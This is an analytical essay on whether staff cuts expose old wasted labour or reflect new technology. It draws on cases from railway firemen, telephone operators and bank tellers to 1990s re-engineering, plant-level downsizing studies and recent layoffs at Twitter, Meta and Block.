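The docks therefore had both long-standing waste and newly redundant work, and the order of events helps to tell them apart. If containers had arrived in 1960, at the same time as the agreement, the productivity figures would have shown a single jump, and the shipping companies could have credited all of it to containers.

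### Railways: a job that outlived its purpose

A fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal and watched the boiler. Diesel engines have no fire or boiler, but a 1937 agreement between American railways and the firemen's union kept a fireman on all but the smallest diesels. By the late 1950s diesels had replaced nearly all the steam engines, but the firemen were still aboard. The railways called this featherbedding, meaning a union's insistence on jobs that had no purpose. The union answered that a second person in the cab watched the track and could stop the train if the driver collapsed.

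In 1959 the railways demanded the right to remove firemen from freight trains and from the yards where crews assemble trains. A presidential commission largely agreed in 1962, but the union did not accept its advice. With a national strike approaching, Congress passed a law in August 1963 that forced both sides into arbitration, the first peacetime law of its kind in the United States. That November the arbitrators allowed the railways to abolish about 90 per cent of firemen's posts in freight and yard service.

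The ruling protected the firemen more than their jobs. Men with at least ten years' service could stay until they retired or were promoted. Those with two to ten years could stay unless the railway offered them a comparable job, and those with less than two could be dismissed with severance pay. The award lapsed after two years, and the dispute continued in the courts until a settlement in 1972. Canada had reached a similar result earlier and with less trouble. A royal commission found in 1958 that freight and yard diesels did not need firemen, and the Canadian Pacific railway eliminated the posts as men left.

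Removing the fireman from a freight train raises output per crew member, but the train runs no faster and burns as much fuel. Schmitz contrasts this with the iron mines, where work rules also kept machines idle, so loosening the rules saved fuel and equipment as well as wages.

But railwaymen also learned to drive by working as firemen. A railway that stopped hiring firemen would eventually run short of experienced drivers, and the 1972 settlement kept some posts for trainees. Firms that now stop hiring juniors because AI can do their routine work may run short of experienced staff in the same way.

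The fireman was essential in 1930 but close to unnecessary by 1955 on most of the trains in dispute. The diesel made the job redundant, and the agreement preserved it long enough for it to become old waste. Whether a redundancy counts as created or exposed therefore depends on when the job is examined. If software made a bookkeeping post unnecessary in 2005 and an AI review uncovers it in 2026, the redundancy is exposed today, although technology created it twenty years ago. This may be true of many of the office jobs that critics call pointless.

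### Telephone exchanges: ninety years to replace a useful worker

Nobody thought telephone operators were idle. In the 1920s they made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, then America's largest employer. An operator at a busy switchboard took 200 to 300 calls an hour, asking each caller for a number and plugging in a wire to make the connection. AT&T worried that it would run out of operators. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, which is about 2 million for a town with 2,000 subscribers and over a billion for a city with 45,000. The city has 22.5 times as many subscribers but about 500 times as many possible connections, so it needs better operators and more of them per subscriber.

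The automatic switch that could replace operators had existed since 1889, when Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented it. AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross explain the first 30 years mostly by how many other activities depended on the operator. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing and helped people who had the wrong number. Dialling needed new telephones, new directories, different accounts and customers willing to do it themselves. It also needed a new way of writing numbers, because callers used to ask for an exchange by name, and they could not dial a name until telephones had letters beside the digits.

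Their model shows why a company may reject a machine that does its own task more cheaply. Suppose that handling a call, including switching, billing and other related work, costs 85 cents when everything is manual. Automating only the switching saves 10 cents of labour but adds 15 cents because the other work no longer fits, so the cost rises to 90 cents. Automating the rest saves another 10 cents and removes the extra 15, so the cost falls to 65 cents. The company has to pay for all these changes, however, and in a small town the savings may never cover them. In Feigenbaum and Gross's data, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities had some dial service by 1940, compared with 7 per cent of places outside the largest 500.

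AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may have made it slow to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that its regulators set prices in a way that rewarded spending on equipment, and that state-run telephone services took 64 years to automate in Britain and 79 in Australia. Those services were also monopolies, so we can learn little from the comparison about how quickly competing firms would have automated.

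Feigenbaum and Gross searched old newspapers for the dates on which American towns switched to dial, and matched them with census records from 1910 to 1940. They compared changes in each town's telephone workforce with those in towns that had not yet switched. The number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30 per cent. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators, but the company still wanted people for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. It hired more clerks and mechanics, and electrical engineers replaced electricians.

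If a town made as many calls as before with a 30 per cent smaller workforce, each worker would handle 43 per cent more calls on average. That figure overstates the labour saved, because callers had taken over part of the job. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) separates such self-service from automation for this reason. An airline's ticket machine, for instance, moves work from the agent to the traveller and may not reduce the total.

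The operators themselves did badly. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed individual women from one census to the next. Ten years after a town switched to dial, its former operators were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Younger women who would once have become operators found other jobs, such as typist, secretary or waitress, and their employment rate did not fall. National employment figures would have shown almost none of the harm to the former operators.

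Telephone operators were useful until the automatic switch and everything around it were ready, so this is a case of created redundancy, and the long delay was spent on reorganisation. Dismissing the operators in 1910 would have stopped the telephones, though a critic who knew that Strowger's switch had existed for two decades might well have wrongly called AT&T overstaffed.

### Banks: the wrong machine

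In the 1970s banks began installing automated teller machines, named for the workers they were meant to replace. According to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026), a transaction cost a bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a human teller. But the number of tellers did not fall. Bessen (2015) explains that a typical city branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and accounts.

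Bessen's own figures imply slightly fewer tellers in the cities, which slightly weakens a story that economists and politicians have often repeated as proof that automation need not reduce employment. A fall from 20 to 13 tellers per branch, combined with 43 per cent more branches, leaves 93 per cent of the original number. Cash machines were also only one reason for the new branches, because lawmakers had been lifting restrictions on where banks could open them. Factors besides cash machines also reduced employment. Morisi (1996), writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, attributed falling employment in banking partly to failures and mergers after the government freed interest rates in the 1980s.

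Bessen argues more broadly that automating most of a job differs from automating all of it. Power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour in a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers rose. By the arithmetic of Amodei's example, people must have bought more than fifty times as much cloth. Bessen finds that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, lift operator, disappeared mainly because of automation.

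Teller employment has since fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 tellers in 2010 and expected little change by 2020. In 2016 it forecast a fall of 8.3 per cent over ten years. By 2025 there were 339,200, about a third fewer than in 2016 and 39 per cent fewer than in 2010. The agency's current edition of *Tellers* projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035. Oks gives lower numbers, 332,000 in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022, because he counts only full-time tellers.

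Oks blames the smartphone. Cash machines took over some of the teller's work, but customers still came to the branch, whereas banking apps removed most of their reasons to come. The timing fits, since the number of branches peaked at over 90,000 around 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because the financial crisis had just ended. But *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, finds that banks closed branches fastest where customers readily move their savings to get a better interest rate. Such customers tend to be younger, better educated and quick to adopt mobile banking. In recent years banks closed about 5 per cent of branches a year where customers were most alert to rates, and under 2 per cent where they were least alert.

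The decline may be slowing. American banks opened 535 more branches than they closed in 2025 and 50 more in the first quarter of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *US branch cuts bottom out as the focus turns to high-value relationships*. More branches won't necessarily mean more tellers, because banks now want branches for financial advice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects video links to let one teller serve several branches. It expects about 26,800 teller vacancies a year as people leave, so banks can reduce the number of tellers largely by not filling them all.

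There is little sign that tellers were unneeded before cash machines arrived, since customers were queuing for them. Some of the later branches may have served mainly to win customers from rivals, as the phone companies' sales teams did, but each bank still needed the staff.

### What set off the cuts and how long they took

| Industry | Was the work unneeded before the new technology? | What set off the cuts | How long they took |
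|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore | Yes, and no important new technology came | Cheap Brazilian ore, or new owners at Robe River | Most of the gain came within about seven years |
| Docks | Partly | Employers bought out the rules, then containers arrived | From 1960 into the 1970s |
| Railways | No, but it was afterwards | Railways' demands and a law imposing arbitration | 35 years from the first diesel agreement to the final settlement |
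| Telephone exchanges | No | Manual switching became too costly in large cities | 59 years across the country, though a small town could switch overnight |
| Banks | No | Customers stopped visiting branches | About 35 years before the decline began, and it continues |

In the mines, on the docks and on the railways, both sides knew for years which posts were in dispute. The rules ended in the mines when the mines' survival was threatened, on the docks in return for a payment, and on the railways through an act of Congress. As in the factories that ignored their advisers' suggestions, knowing about the waste was not enough to end it. An excuse to cut jobs, which Andreessen expects to be enough, is a much weaker force than a competitor selling ore at 20 per cent less. The American railways had a good excuse from the day they bought their first diesel locomotive, but the rules lasted until Congress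 acted.

Industries under pressure could cut old waste very quickly. Output per hour in Minnesota's pellet mines grew by about 12 per cent a year from 1980 to 1987, a rate the American economy as a whole has never approached. Telephone companies and banks took decades to replace useful workers because they had to change so much else first, and teller jobs declined because of a device that nobody had designed to replace tellers. A company that doubles its output per worker within a few years, with little new investment, is therefore more likely to have been overstaffed than one that improves slowly after a long reorganisation. This contrast may be less clear with AI if companies can fit it into existing work more easily than they could an automatic telephone exchange.

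Wasted jobs were also easier to identify in the mines than in an office. The union contract had a written rule against operators repairing machines, so anyone could count the repair staff and estimate how many jobs would go if the rule were dropped. Few companies have a written rule that three analysts must share one analyst's work, so finding out whether they need all three means comparing many firms that cut staff with similar firms that did not.

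## What plant and company records show about downsizing and computers

Thirty years before AI agents, American consultants made a similar claim about office computers. Michael Hammer (1990), a consultant and former computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Reengineering Work* that companies gained little from computers because they used them to speed up procedures that should not exist. He told companies to ask what each process was for and then design a new one around the computer, which he called re-engineering. He wrote that big traditional companies carried "armies of unproductive workers".

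His best-known example was the office that paid Ford's suppliers. In the early 1980s it employed more than 500 people in North America, and managers expected new computer systems to cut about a fifth of the jobs. Then they found that Mazda did the same work with five people. After allowing for Mazda's smaller size, they reckoned that Ford's office was five times as big as it should be, so four in five jobs were surplus.

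Ford's clerks were busy comparing each supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. They checked 14 items and spent most of their time on cases where the documents disagreed. Ford then told its suppliers to stop sending invoices. Instead, a clerk at the loading dock looked up the order in a shared database and accepted the goods only if they matched it, and the computer wrote the cheque. Ford cut the staff by 75 per cent wherever it introduced the new process.

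The clerks had been making up for a bad process, like the analyst who reconciles two customer lists. They were wasted labour only if Ford could have dropped invoices without the database. Hammer's account does not settle this, because he does not describe what equipment Mazda used. The 75 per cent figure also overstates the labour saved, because dock clerks and buyers took over some of the checking. At least one supplier kept printing invoices because its accounts depended on them, then threw them away.

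Hammer also described an insurer that took 22 days to process an application, although staff worked on it for only 17 minutes. The application spent most of the 22 days waiting while staff dealt with others, so the delay did not mean that staff were idle. Clearing the queues would please customers without making anyone surplus. Mutual Benefit Life, another insurer, saved labour by giving each application to one person equipped with software, instead of up to 19 people in five departments. These case managers handled more than twice as many new applications as the company could before, and it eliminated 100 posts in its field offices. New Jersey's regulators still took over the company in 1991, after it lost money on property.

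Hammer's clearest case of useless work came from a third insurer, whose regional offices regularly sent reports that headquarters staff filed and never used. Nobody in the regional offices knew the reports went unused. A company planning a new computer system might well discover such reports, as people who expect AI to reveal useless tasks would predict.

### How re-engineering projects fared

In 1993 Hammer and James Champy, who ran the consulting firm CSC Index, published a bestseller, *Reengineering the Corporation*. A year later 69 per cent of American companies had some re-engineering under way, according to a CSC Index survey cited in Balachandran's *Business Process Reengineering* (1999). CSC Index sold re-engineering and had reason to make it look popular, but a 1996 survey by the pollster Louis Harris found that 60 per cent of companies had undertaken a formal project in the previous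 two years, mainly to cut costs.

People often say that 70 per cent of re-engineering projects failed. Pruijt's *Multiple personalities* (1998) traces the figure to Hammer and Champy themselves, who put failures at 50 to 70 per cent. StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* recounts that they called this an "unscientific estimate" and counted a project as a failure if it did not achieve the dramatic results the company intended. By that standard, a company that hoped to halve its costs but cut them by a third would have failed. Hammer wrote in 1995 that re-engineering had no inherent success or failure rate.

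The claim became stronger as others repeated it. *Revisiting Reengineering*, in strategy+business, includes the claim that studies had established that at least 70 per cent of projects made things worse, but it names none of the studies. In 2000 Harvard professors Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria applied the 70 per cent figure to all organisational change, again without a source. For *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011), Mark Hughes of Brighton Business School checked five publications that gave the figure and found no valid and reliable evidence for it. Nobody knows what share of re-engineering projects failed.

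Individual cases show more about what went wrong. Thomas Davenport, another founder of the movement, was advising the telephone company Pacific Bell around 1994 when it announced that re-engineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs. He knew that the new processes were far too incomplete to show how many people they would need. Thirty years later, he and other researchers found that many companies had cut jobs in anticipation of AI.

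In a case that Pruijt cites, United Parcel Service redesigned its delivery rounds to make them faster and supervised its drivers more closely. It then found that customers cared more about talking to the driver than about getting parcels by 10.30 in the morning. The company hired more drivers and gave them more time at each stop, although a time study would have counted those conversations as waste.

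### Factories that grew and factories that shrank

Consultants publicise their most dramatic cases, which are a poor guide to the typical company. Census records also cover ordinary factories. Baily, Bartelsman and Haltiwanger (1994) used them in *Downsizing and Productivity Growth* to test the belief, common at the time, that American manufacturing had become more productive in the 1980s by shedding workers. They sorted about 146,500 plants that were operating in both 1977 and 1987 by whether employment and output per worker had risen or fallen.

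The table shows the change in each group over the ten years. The last column shows how much each group contributed to the growth of output per worker across all the plants, which was 2.21 per cent a year.

| Group | Share of plants | Workers | Output | Output per worker | Contribution, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added staff, productivity rose | 30% | +60% | +143% | +52% | +1.35 |
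| Cut staff, productivity rose | 26% | −38% | +2% | +65% | +1.83 |
| Cut staff, productivity fell | 14% | −37% | −48% | −18% | −0.35 |
| Added staff, productivity fell | 30% | +71% | +18% | −31% | −0.61 |

Plants that grew and became more productive contributed about three quarters as much to productivity growth as plants that cut staff and became more productive. The gap is narrower if output is measured as value added, which leaves out the cost of bought-in materials. Productivity then grows by 3.39 per cent a year, with the growing plants contributing 2.18 points and the plants that cut staff 2.56. Without computer makers, the growing plants' contribution falls to 1.88 points.

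The two groups that cut staff did so by almost the same proportion, but one produced slightly more than before and the other about half as much. The size of a cut therefore does not show whether the workers were needed. Falling sales probably explain much of the difference in output, because a plant that loses half its orders has to dismiss people whether or not it was overstaffed.

About 65 per cent of the plants that cut staff became more productive, compared with half of those that added staff. Part of this gap may come from errors in the records, because a plant whose records undercounted its workers in 1987 would seem to have both shrunk and become more productive.

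The plants that lost 38 per cent of their workers and none of their output resemble both the overstaffed firm and the automating firm in the earlier example. The census data do not include the reasons workers left, so they cannot be used to tell the two apart. Baily and his colleagues could check a third possibility, that plants had handed work to outside suppliers. The shrinking group accounts for about 82 per cent of total growth before subtracting bought-in materials and about 75 per cent afterwards, so outsourcing probably played only a modest part.

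Some industries fit the popular story. In steel and other basic metals, about 58 per cent of jobs were in plants that cut staff and became more productive, compared with 37 per cent in manufacturing as a whole. But a plant's industry, region, size, ownership and initial wages together explained less than 15 per cent of the differences in productivity growth. The rest came from factors specific to each plant, perhaps its managers or its workers' skills, which recalls Leibenstein's two Egyptian refineries. If surplus staff were as universal as Andreessen says, plants under the same pressures should have had more similar results.

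### What cutting staff costs at first

The census figures compare two years a decade apart, so they miss what happens just after a cut. In *Labor Productivity*, Baily, Bartelsman and Haltiwanger (1996) followed 8,669 large plants every year from 1972 to 1988. These were fewer than 2.5 per cent of American plants but made nearly half of all manufacturing output. Output per hour fell in recessions and rose in booms, which economists often explained by labour hoarding.

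The three economists reasoned that a plant with a growing business has the most reason to keep its workers through a slump. Output per hour should fall most at plants that expected to grow if hoarding is the main explanation, and at plants that were shrinking for good if cutting staff itself disrupts production. They forecast each plant's future from information available before 1979, to avoid sorting the plants by what the recession did to them.

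Output per hour depended much more on customers' demand at plants that were likely to shrink than at growing plants. The estimated effect of demand was 0.36 for shrinking plants with rising productivity and 0.52 for those with falling productivity, compared with 0.05 and 0.18 for growing plants. Baily and his colleagues concluded that hoarding played little or no part, and that the largest cause was a productivity penalty from downsizing. A factory takes time to rearrange its work for fewer people, and its output per hour drops in the meantime.

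People with nothing to do can leave without disrupting anything, so the penalty suggests that many of the workers who left had been useful, at least until the plant reorganised. Alternatively, union contracts or notice periods may have kept shrinking plants from dismissing people as fast as their orders fell, leaving them with more idle workers than they wanted. The paper notes that hoarding idle workers was common in car assembly plants, probably because of the industry's labour contracts.

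In a study published in 1985, Jon Fay and James Medoff measured labour hoarding directly by asking managers at 168 American manufacturing plants about the low point of their plant's most recent downturn. The typical plant had paid for about 8 per cent more hours of blue-collar work than it needed for production. About half of the extra hours went on other useful work, such as maintenance and training, leaving about 4 per cent as hoarded labour.

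Cutting those hours would have raised output per hour by roughly 4 per cent when factories had the most people to spare. Even the smallest surplus that fits Andreessen's remarks is several times larger. He was talking mostly about offices, whereas Fay and Medoff asked about factory workers, so the comparison is not entirely fair to him. Their question would also miss waste that managers took for granted. An iron ore manager in Minnesota who had always needed a mechanic to change a fuse might well have counted the mechanic as necessary.

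### Higher profits without higher productivity

*Downsizing in America*, a 2003 book by Baumol, Blinder and Wolff on the layoffs of the 1980s and early 1990s, found that downsizing raised companies' profits but not their productivity. Profits rose because companies spent less on wages relative to what they produced.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each paid £40,000 a year, who make 1,000 units. It dismisses 20 of them, output falls to 800 units, and it cuts the pay of the rest to £36,000, which they perhaps accept because they fear losing their jobs too. Output per worker is still ten units, but labour cost per unit falls from £4,000 to £3,600. Shareholders gain at the workers' expense, although the dismissed workers were as useful as those who stayed.

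Some firms got more work for the same pay. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books described a researcher at a brokerage house who analysed food companies. After staff cuts, her boss gave her drinks companies as well, which added perhaps six to eight hours to her working week.

Nearly half of the large firms that announced major layoffs increased their workforce by more than 10 per cent within two or three years. If most of the dismissed workers had been surplus, fewer firms should have needed to hire again so soon. But the firms often hired different people from those they had dismissed. Baumol and his colleagues thought that rapid technical change was the main trigger of lasting cuts, and that companies replaced their least skilled workers with people better able to use the new technology. A firm that dismisses 1,000 clerks and hires 1,100 technicians, for example, has reorganised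 its workforce.

Other findings in the book suggest that some of the jobs cut may already have been wasted. Marginal Revolution's *Facts about downsizing* (2004) notes that unionised industries and those with more foreign competition were more likely to downsize. Iron ore mining was unionised and faced foreign competition, and its mines more than doubled their productivity. An average of no productivity gain can therefore include a few industries with very large gains.

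The evidence on pay also conflicts. In the factory study by Baily and his colleagues, average real pay rose most at plants that cut staff and became more productive. Annual pay there rose by about $1,900 in 1982 dollars over the decade, compared with about $700 at plants that grew and became more productive. The wage squeeze could still be real, because average pay rises when the lowest-paid workers leave, even if nobody gets a rise.

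In the *Journal of Management* in 2010, Deepak Datta and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies of downsizing. They found mixed results for profits, but share prices fell more often than they rose when companies announced cuts. Oded Palmon and colleagues reported in 1997 that share prices tended to rise when a company said it was cutting jobs to become more efficient, and to fall when it blamed weak demand. Companies therefore had a motive to present job cuts as efficiency measures long before they could attribute them to AI.

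The review could not settle whether downsizing causes good or bad results, because firms in trouble downsize more.

### What firms changed before computers paid

Hammer's diagnosis of the trouble with computers held up better than his estimate of the workforce. In a study published in 2002, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt combined records of computer spending at about 300 large American companies with a mid-1990s survey of how those companies organised work. The survey covered who set the pace and method of work, and whether a company used self-managing teams.

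Companies that spent more on computers also tended to let employees make more decisions, use teams, and hire and train more skilled people. Computers contributed more to output at companies that worked this way. In 1998 Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that companies combining computers with decentralised work had an advantage of about 5 per cent over companies with neither. A company that bought computers without changing the work could do worse than one that did neither.

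A sales clerk with a computer can see the stock records, the customer's history and the credit rules. If the clerk still has to send each order to a supervisor for approval, the company has paid for the information but the customer waits as long as before. Letting the clerk decide saves the supervisor's time but requires the clerk to have better judgement, so the company has to train its clerks or hire different ones.

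Well-run companies may be better at both buying computers and organising work, in which case neither would cause the other's success. Bresnahan and his colleagues tried to allow for this, but they had surveyed each company's organisation only once, so they could not see how it changed. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tracked computer spending over time in a separate study of 527 large companies. Over a single year, extra computers raised output by about as much as they cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large, which suggests companies needed years to make the changes that went with the computers.

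Some of this delayed gain may have come from removing old waste. A company that rewrites its approval rules around a new computer system may discover that approvals never needed three signatures. But companies that used computers well wanted more skilled workers, and the gains kept growing for years, so much of the change was probably reorganisation.

### Routine jobs and recessions

Companies may have had the technology to do without some workers for years before dismissing them. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied why American employment recovered so slowly after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. They looked at routine jobs, which follow set procedures, such as bookkeeping or operating a machine. They found that essentially all the loss of these jobs since the mid-1980s had happened during downturns. Earlier recessions had also destroyed routine jobs, but those jobs had come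 back. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that if routine jobs had also come back after the three later recessions, total employment would have recovered much as it used to.

Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn looked for the mechanism by comparing online job advertisements in American cities that the 2007–09 recession hit hard with those in cities it hit less. In the hard-hit cities, employers began asking for more education, experience and computer skills, and they were still doing so at the end of 2015, long after most of the unemployment had gone. The change was largest in routine office jobs. The same cities and firms also invested more in equipment, as one would expect if employers had used the recession to replace routine workers with machines and people who could run them.

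Other economists dispute parts of this account. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan pointed out in 2015 that jobs in the middle of the pay range are concentrated in construction and manufacturing, which shrink in any recession. That can explain the timing of the losses, but not why the jobs fail to return. Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that employers raised their requirements when many people were looking for work and relaxed them as the labour market recovered. Some of the upgrading in hard-hit cities may therefore have happened because employers had more applicants to choose from.

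Evidence from other countries is the hardest to reconcile with a technological explanation. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. Outside the United States, employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, and industries with more routine work did no worse than others. Firms in Germany or France could buy the same software as American firms, so something else about the United States, such as weaker unions or easier dismissal, must have affected whether routine workers got their jobs back.

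Goldman Sachs relies on the American pattern for its present forecast, but even if the pattern is real, it fits both redundancy that a recession exposes and redundancy that software creates. Firms may use a slump to shed clerks they did not need, as in the models of Berger and of Koenders and Rogerson, or to replace useful ones with software. The date when a firm installed the software would distinguish the two cases. If a company bought accounting software in 2003, kept all ten of its bookkeepers and dismissed six of them in 2009 without losing any output, those six were already surplus. If it bought the software in 2009, it used the recession to replace people who had been doing necessary work. Hershbein and Kahn found that investment rose along with skill requirements, which favours the second explanation, since a company that is only shedding idle clerks does not need to buy anything.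 But their figures cover equipment in general, so a company might have bought better computers for the four bookkeepers who stayed and still have been overstaffed by six since 2003.

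## What happened to output after deep staff cuts since 2022

If much of a company's labour is wasted, the company should be able to dismiss many people at once and produce as much as before, even without AI to do their work. Since 2022, four well-known companies and the American government have made cuts deep enough to provide a rough test of this.

| Employer | Staff before | Staff after | Fall | Could AI have taken over the work? |
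|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | About 7,500 (October 2022) | About 1,500 (April 2023) | 80% | No. ChatGPT came out a month after the takeover |
| Meta | 87,314 (September 2022) | 67,317 (December 2023) | 23% | Very little of it |
| Block | Over 10,000 (February 2026) | Just under 6,000 (planned) | Over 40% | Some of it, especially programming |
| Klarna | 5,527 (December 2022) | 2,907 (September 2025) | 47% | Some of it, especially customer service |
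| US government, civilian staff | About 2.4 million (January 2025) | About 2.15 million (December 2025) | 10% | Very little of it |

### Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and soon cut more than 3,700 jobs, half the total, according to *Twitter users report broad outage in latest service problem* (Thomson, 2023). He then told the remaining staff to commit to "hardcore" work or leave, and many left. *Twitter is down to fewer than 550 full-time engineers* (CNBC, 2023) put the active staff at about 1,300 in January 2023, though Musk said there were about 2,300. The company was still paying another 1,400 people who were no longer working. By April, more than 80 per cent of the employees had gone, TechCentral reported.

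Twitter kept running, which surprised many engineers, but it broke down more often. The monitoring group NetBlocks counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. Business Insider reported that junior employees were running systems they did not know, which made failures more likely. Musk acknowledged the glitches but said they had not lasted long.

Twitter also kept releasing products. Its first attempt to sell verification badges, in November 2022, let people impersonate real companies, and Musk suspended it within days. Over the following year the company relaunched the badges and added longer posts and voice and video calls. A social network can run for some time on software that its former staff wrote.

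Content moderation suffered more clearly. Australia's online safety regulator, which can require companies to answer its questions, reported in January 2024 that Twitter had cut its safety engineers from 279 to 55. The company took 20 per cent longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75 per cent longer to respond to reports of hateful private messages. Daniel Hickey and colleagues found in 2025 that hate speech was about 50 per cent higher for months after Musk's takeover. But Musk had also reinstated thousands of banned accounts, so a full safety team working under his rules might have allowed much of the same material.

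Revenue is a poor measure of the cuts' effect because advertisers had other reasons to leave. General Motors paused its advertising the day after Musk took over, a week before the mass layoffs. IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. The cuts probably caused some of the loss, since advertisers wanted moderators to keep their advertisements away from hateful posts and had lost many of the sales staff they dealt with, but nobody can say how much.

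X is still a smaller business than Twitter was. The SpaceX unit that contains both X and Musk's AI company xAI took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), about a third less than Twitter alone once took in per quarter. Advertising revenue rose by $116 million in 2025 after an earlier fall of around $2 billion, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was A Fantasy*. Social Media Today reported that X has about 550 million users, fewer than the 600 million X had claimed. Before the takeover, Twitter instead published its number of daily users who could be shown advertisements, so the figures do not show whether its audience grew.

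Of the five cases, Twitter comes closest to supporting Andreessen. Four fifths of the staff left, no AI replaced them, and the main service survived, which is hard to explain unless many of them weren't needed to run it. But some had been doing work that Musk chose to give up, such as moderation, and the company lost that output. Fox Business' *Musk slashes Twitter down to about 1,000 employees* reports that Musk told the BBC in 2023 that the company would go bankrupt without immediate cuts. A company in that position may dismiss useful people too, and Fortune (2026) notes that Musk hired some of them back.

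We cannot tell from output per worker how many of the people Twitter dismissed were wasted labour. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had halved. If all revenue had halved while four fifths of the staff left, revenue per employee would still have risen to two and a half times its earlier level. Measuring the wasted labour would require a comparison with a Twitter that had the same owner, rules and public quarrels but had kept its staff.

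### Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed much less about its business when it cut staff. It dismissed about 11,000 people in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 cuts the following March. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. He later wrote that many things had gone faster after the first round, and that he had underestimated how much low-priority projects distracted everyone else.

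Meta's revenue rose from $116.6 billion in 2022 to $134.9 billion in 2023, and its revenue per employee rose by half. It also launched a new social network, Threads, in July 2023. If the fifth of its staff that Meta cut had been essential to current output, some sign of the loss should have appeared by then.

Other things also helped Meta. Apple made it harder to track iPhone users in 2021, which hurt Meta's advertising in 2022, but by 2023 Meta had found ways round the problem. Its revenue from advertisers in China, many of them retailers selling abroad, rose by about $6 billion, a third of its total revenue increase. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a rough comparison. It ended 2023 with about 4 per cent fewer staff than a year earlier, and its revenue grew by 9 per cent. Apple's change had hurt Google's search advertising much less, so Google had less to recover, and its slower growth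 does not show that Meta gained by cutting more deeply.

Meta then rehired, reaching 78,865 employees by the end of 2025, 17 per cent above the low point but about 10 per cent below the peak. Revenue that year was $201 billion. The business had grown by half since 2023 and Meta wanted different people, especially AI specialists, so the rehiring does not show that the dismissed workers had been needed. Meta was also spending far more on data centres, so equipment contributed a lot to the growth since 2023.

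The case that Meta was overstaffed earlier is good, and in Zuckerberg's account some of the waste came from projects that kept other people busy. The company's losses are harder to measure, because many of the people it dismissed were working on things that might have earned money years later, and accounts don't record the value of products that were never built. Later cuts are a different case. In March 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to dismiss up to 20 per cent of its staff while committing $600 billion to data centres and AI researchers. Uri Gal concludes in *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (University of Sydney, 2026) that Meta would be cutting those jobs to help pay for AI, not because AI had taken over the work.

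### Block

Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on 26 February, announced that the payments company would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Dorsey wrote in a letter included in the filing that a much smaller staff using Block's own AI tools can "do more and do it better". The shares rose almost 20 per cent.

Block's staff more than tripled, from 3,900 at the end of 2019 to 12,500 three years later, according to an X user cited by The Decoder. Dorsey admitted that he had hired too many people during the pandemic and had wrongly built separate organisations for Block's two main businesses, Square, which serves shops, and Cash App, which serves consumers. He said Block had corrected the duplication in 2024 and that overhiring was only part of the explanation. In December 2026 Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a Spanish article, reported that he blamed a chain of command that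 slowed the flow of information. Block could have fixed this poor organisation without AI.

Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, said "I don't think this is about bloat" in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). She pointed to gross profit (revenue less direct costs) per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while the company grew to 13,000 people. It reached $1 million in 2025 and should reach $2 million in 2026.

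These numbers do little to support her claim. A software company can sell the same product to more customers, so its gross profit per employee should rise as it grows. If the ratio stayed flat while staff tripled, that is compatible with a growing surplus of staff. The jump to $2 million also doesn't show that AI made people more productive. Block expects gross profit of $12.63 billion in 2026, which is about $2.1 million for each of 6,000 employees. With 10,000 employees it would have been $1.26 million. Most of the rise from $1 million therefore comes from dividing by fewer people, whatever the reason they left.

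Block's record before the big cut is more informative. Its staff fell from 13,000 in late 2023 to just over 10,000 in early 2026, while its yearly gross profit rose from $7.5 billion to $10.4 billion. Its AI agent, goose, was in use for only about the last 18 months of that period. Some of the roughly 3,000 jobs that went were probably surplus already. By the time of the February announcement, Fortune (2026) had also reported that up to 10 per cent of the remaining staff were at risk in annual performance reviews.

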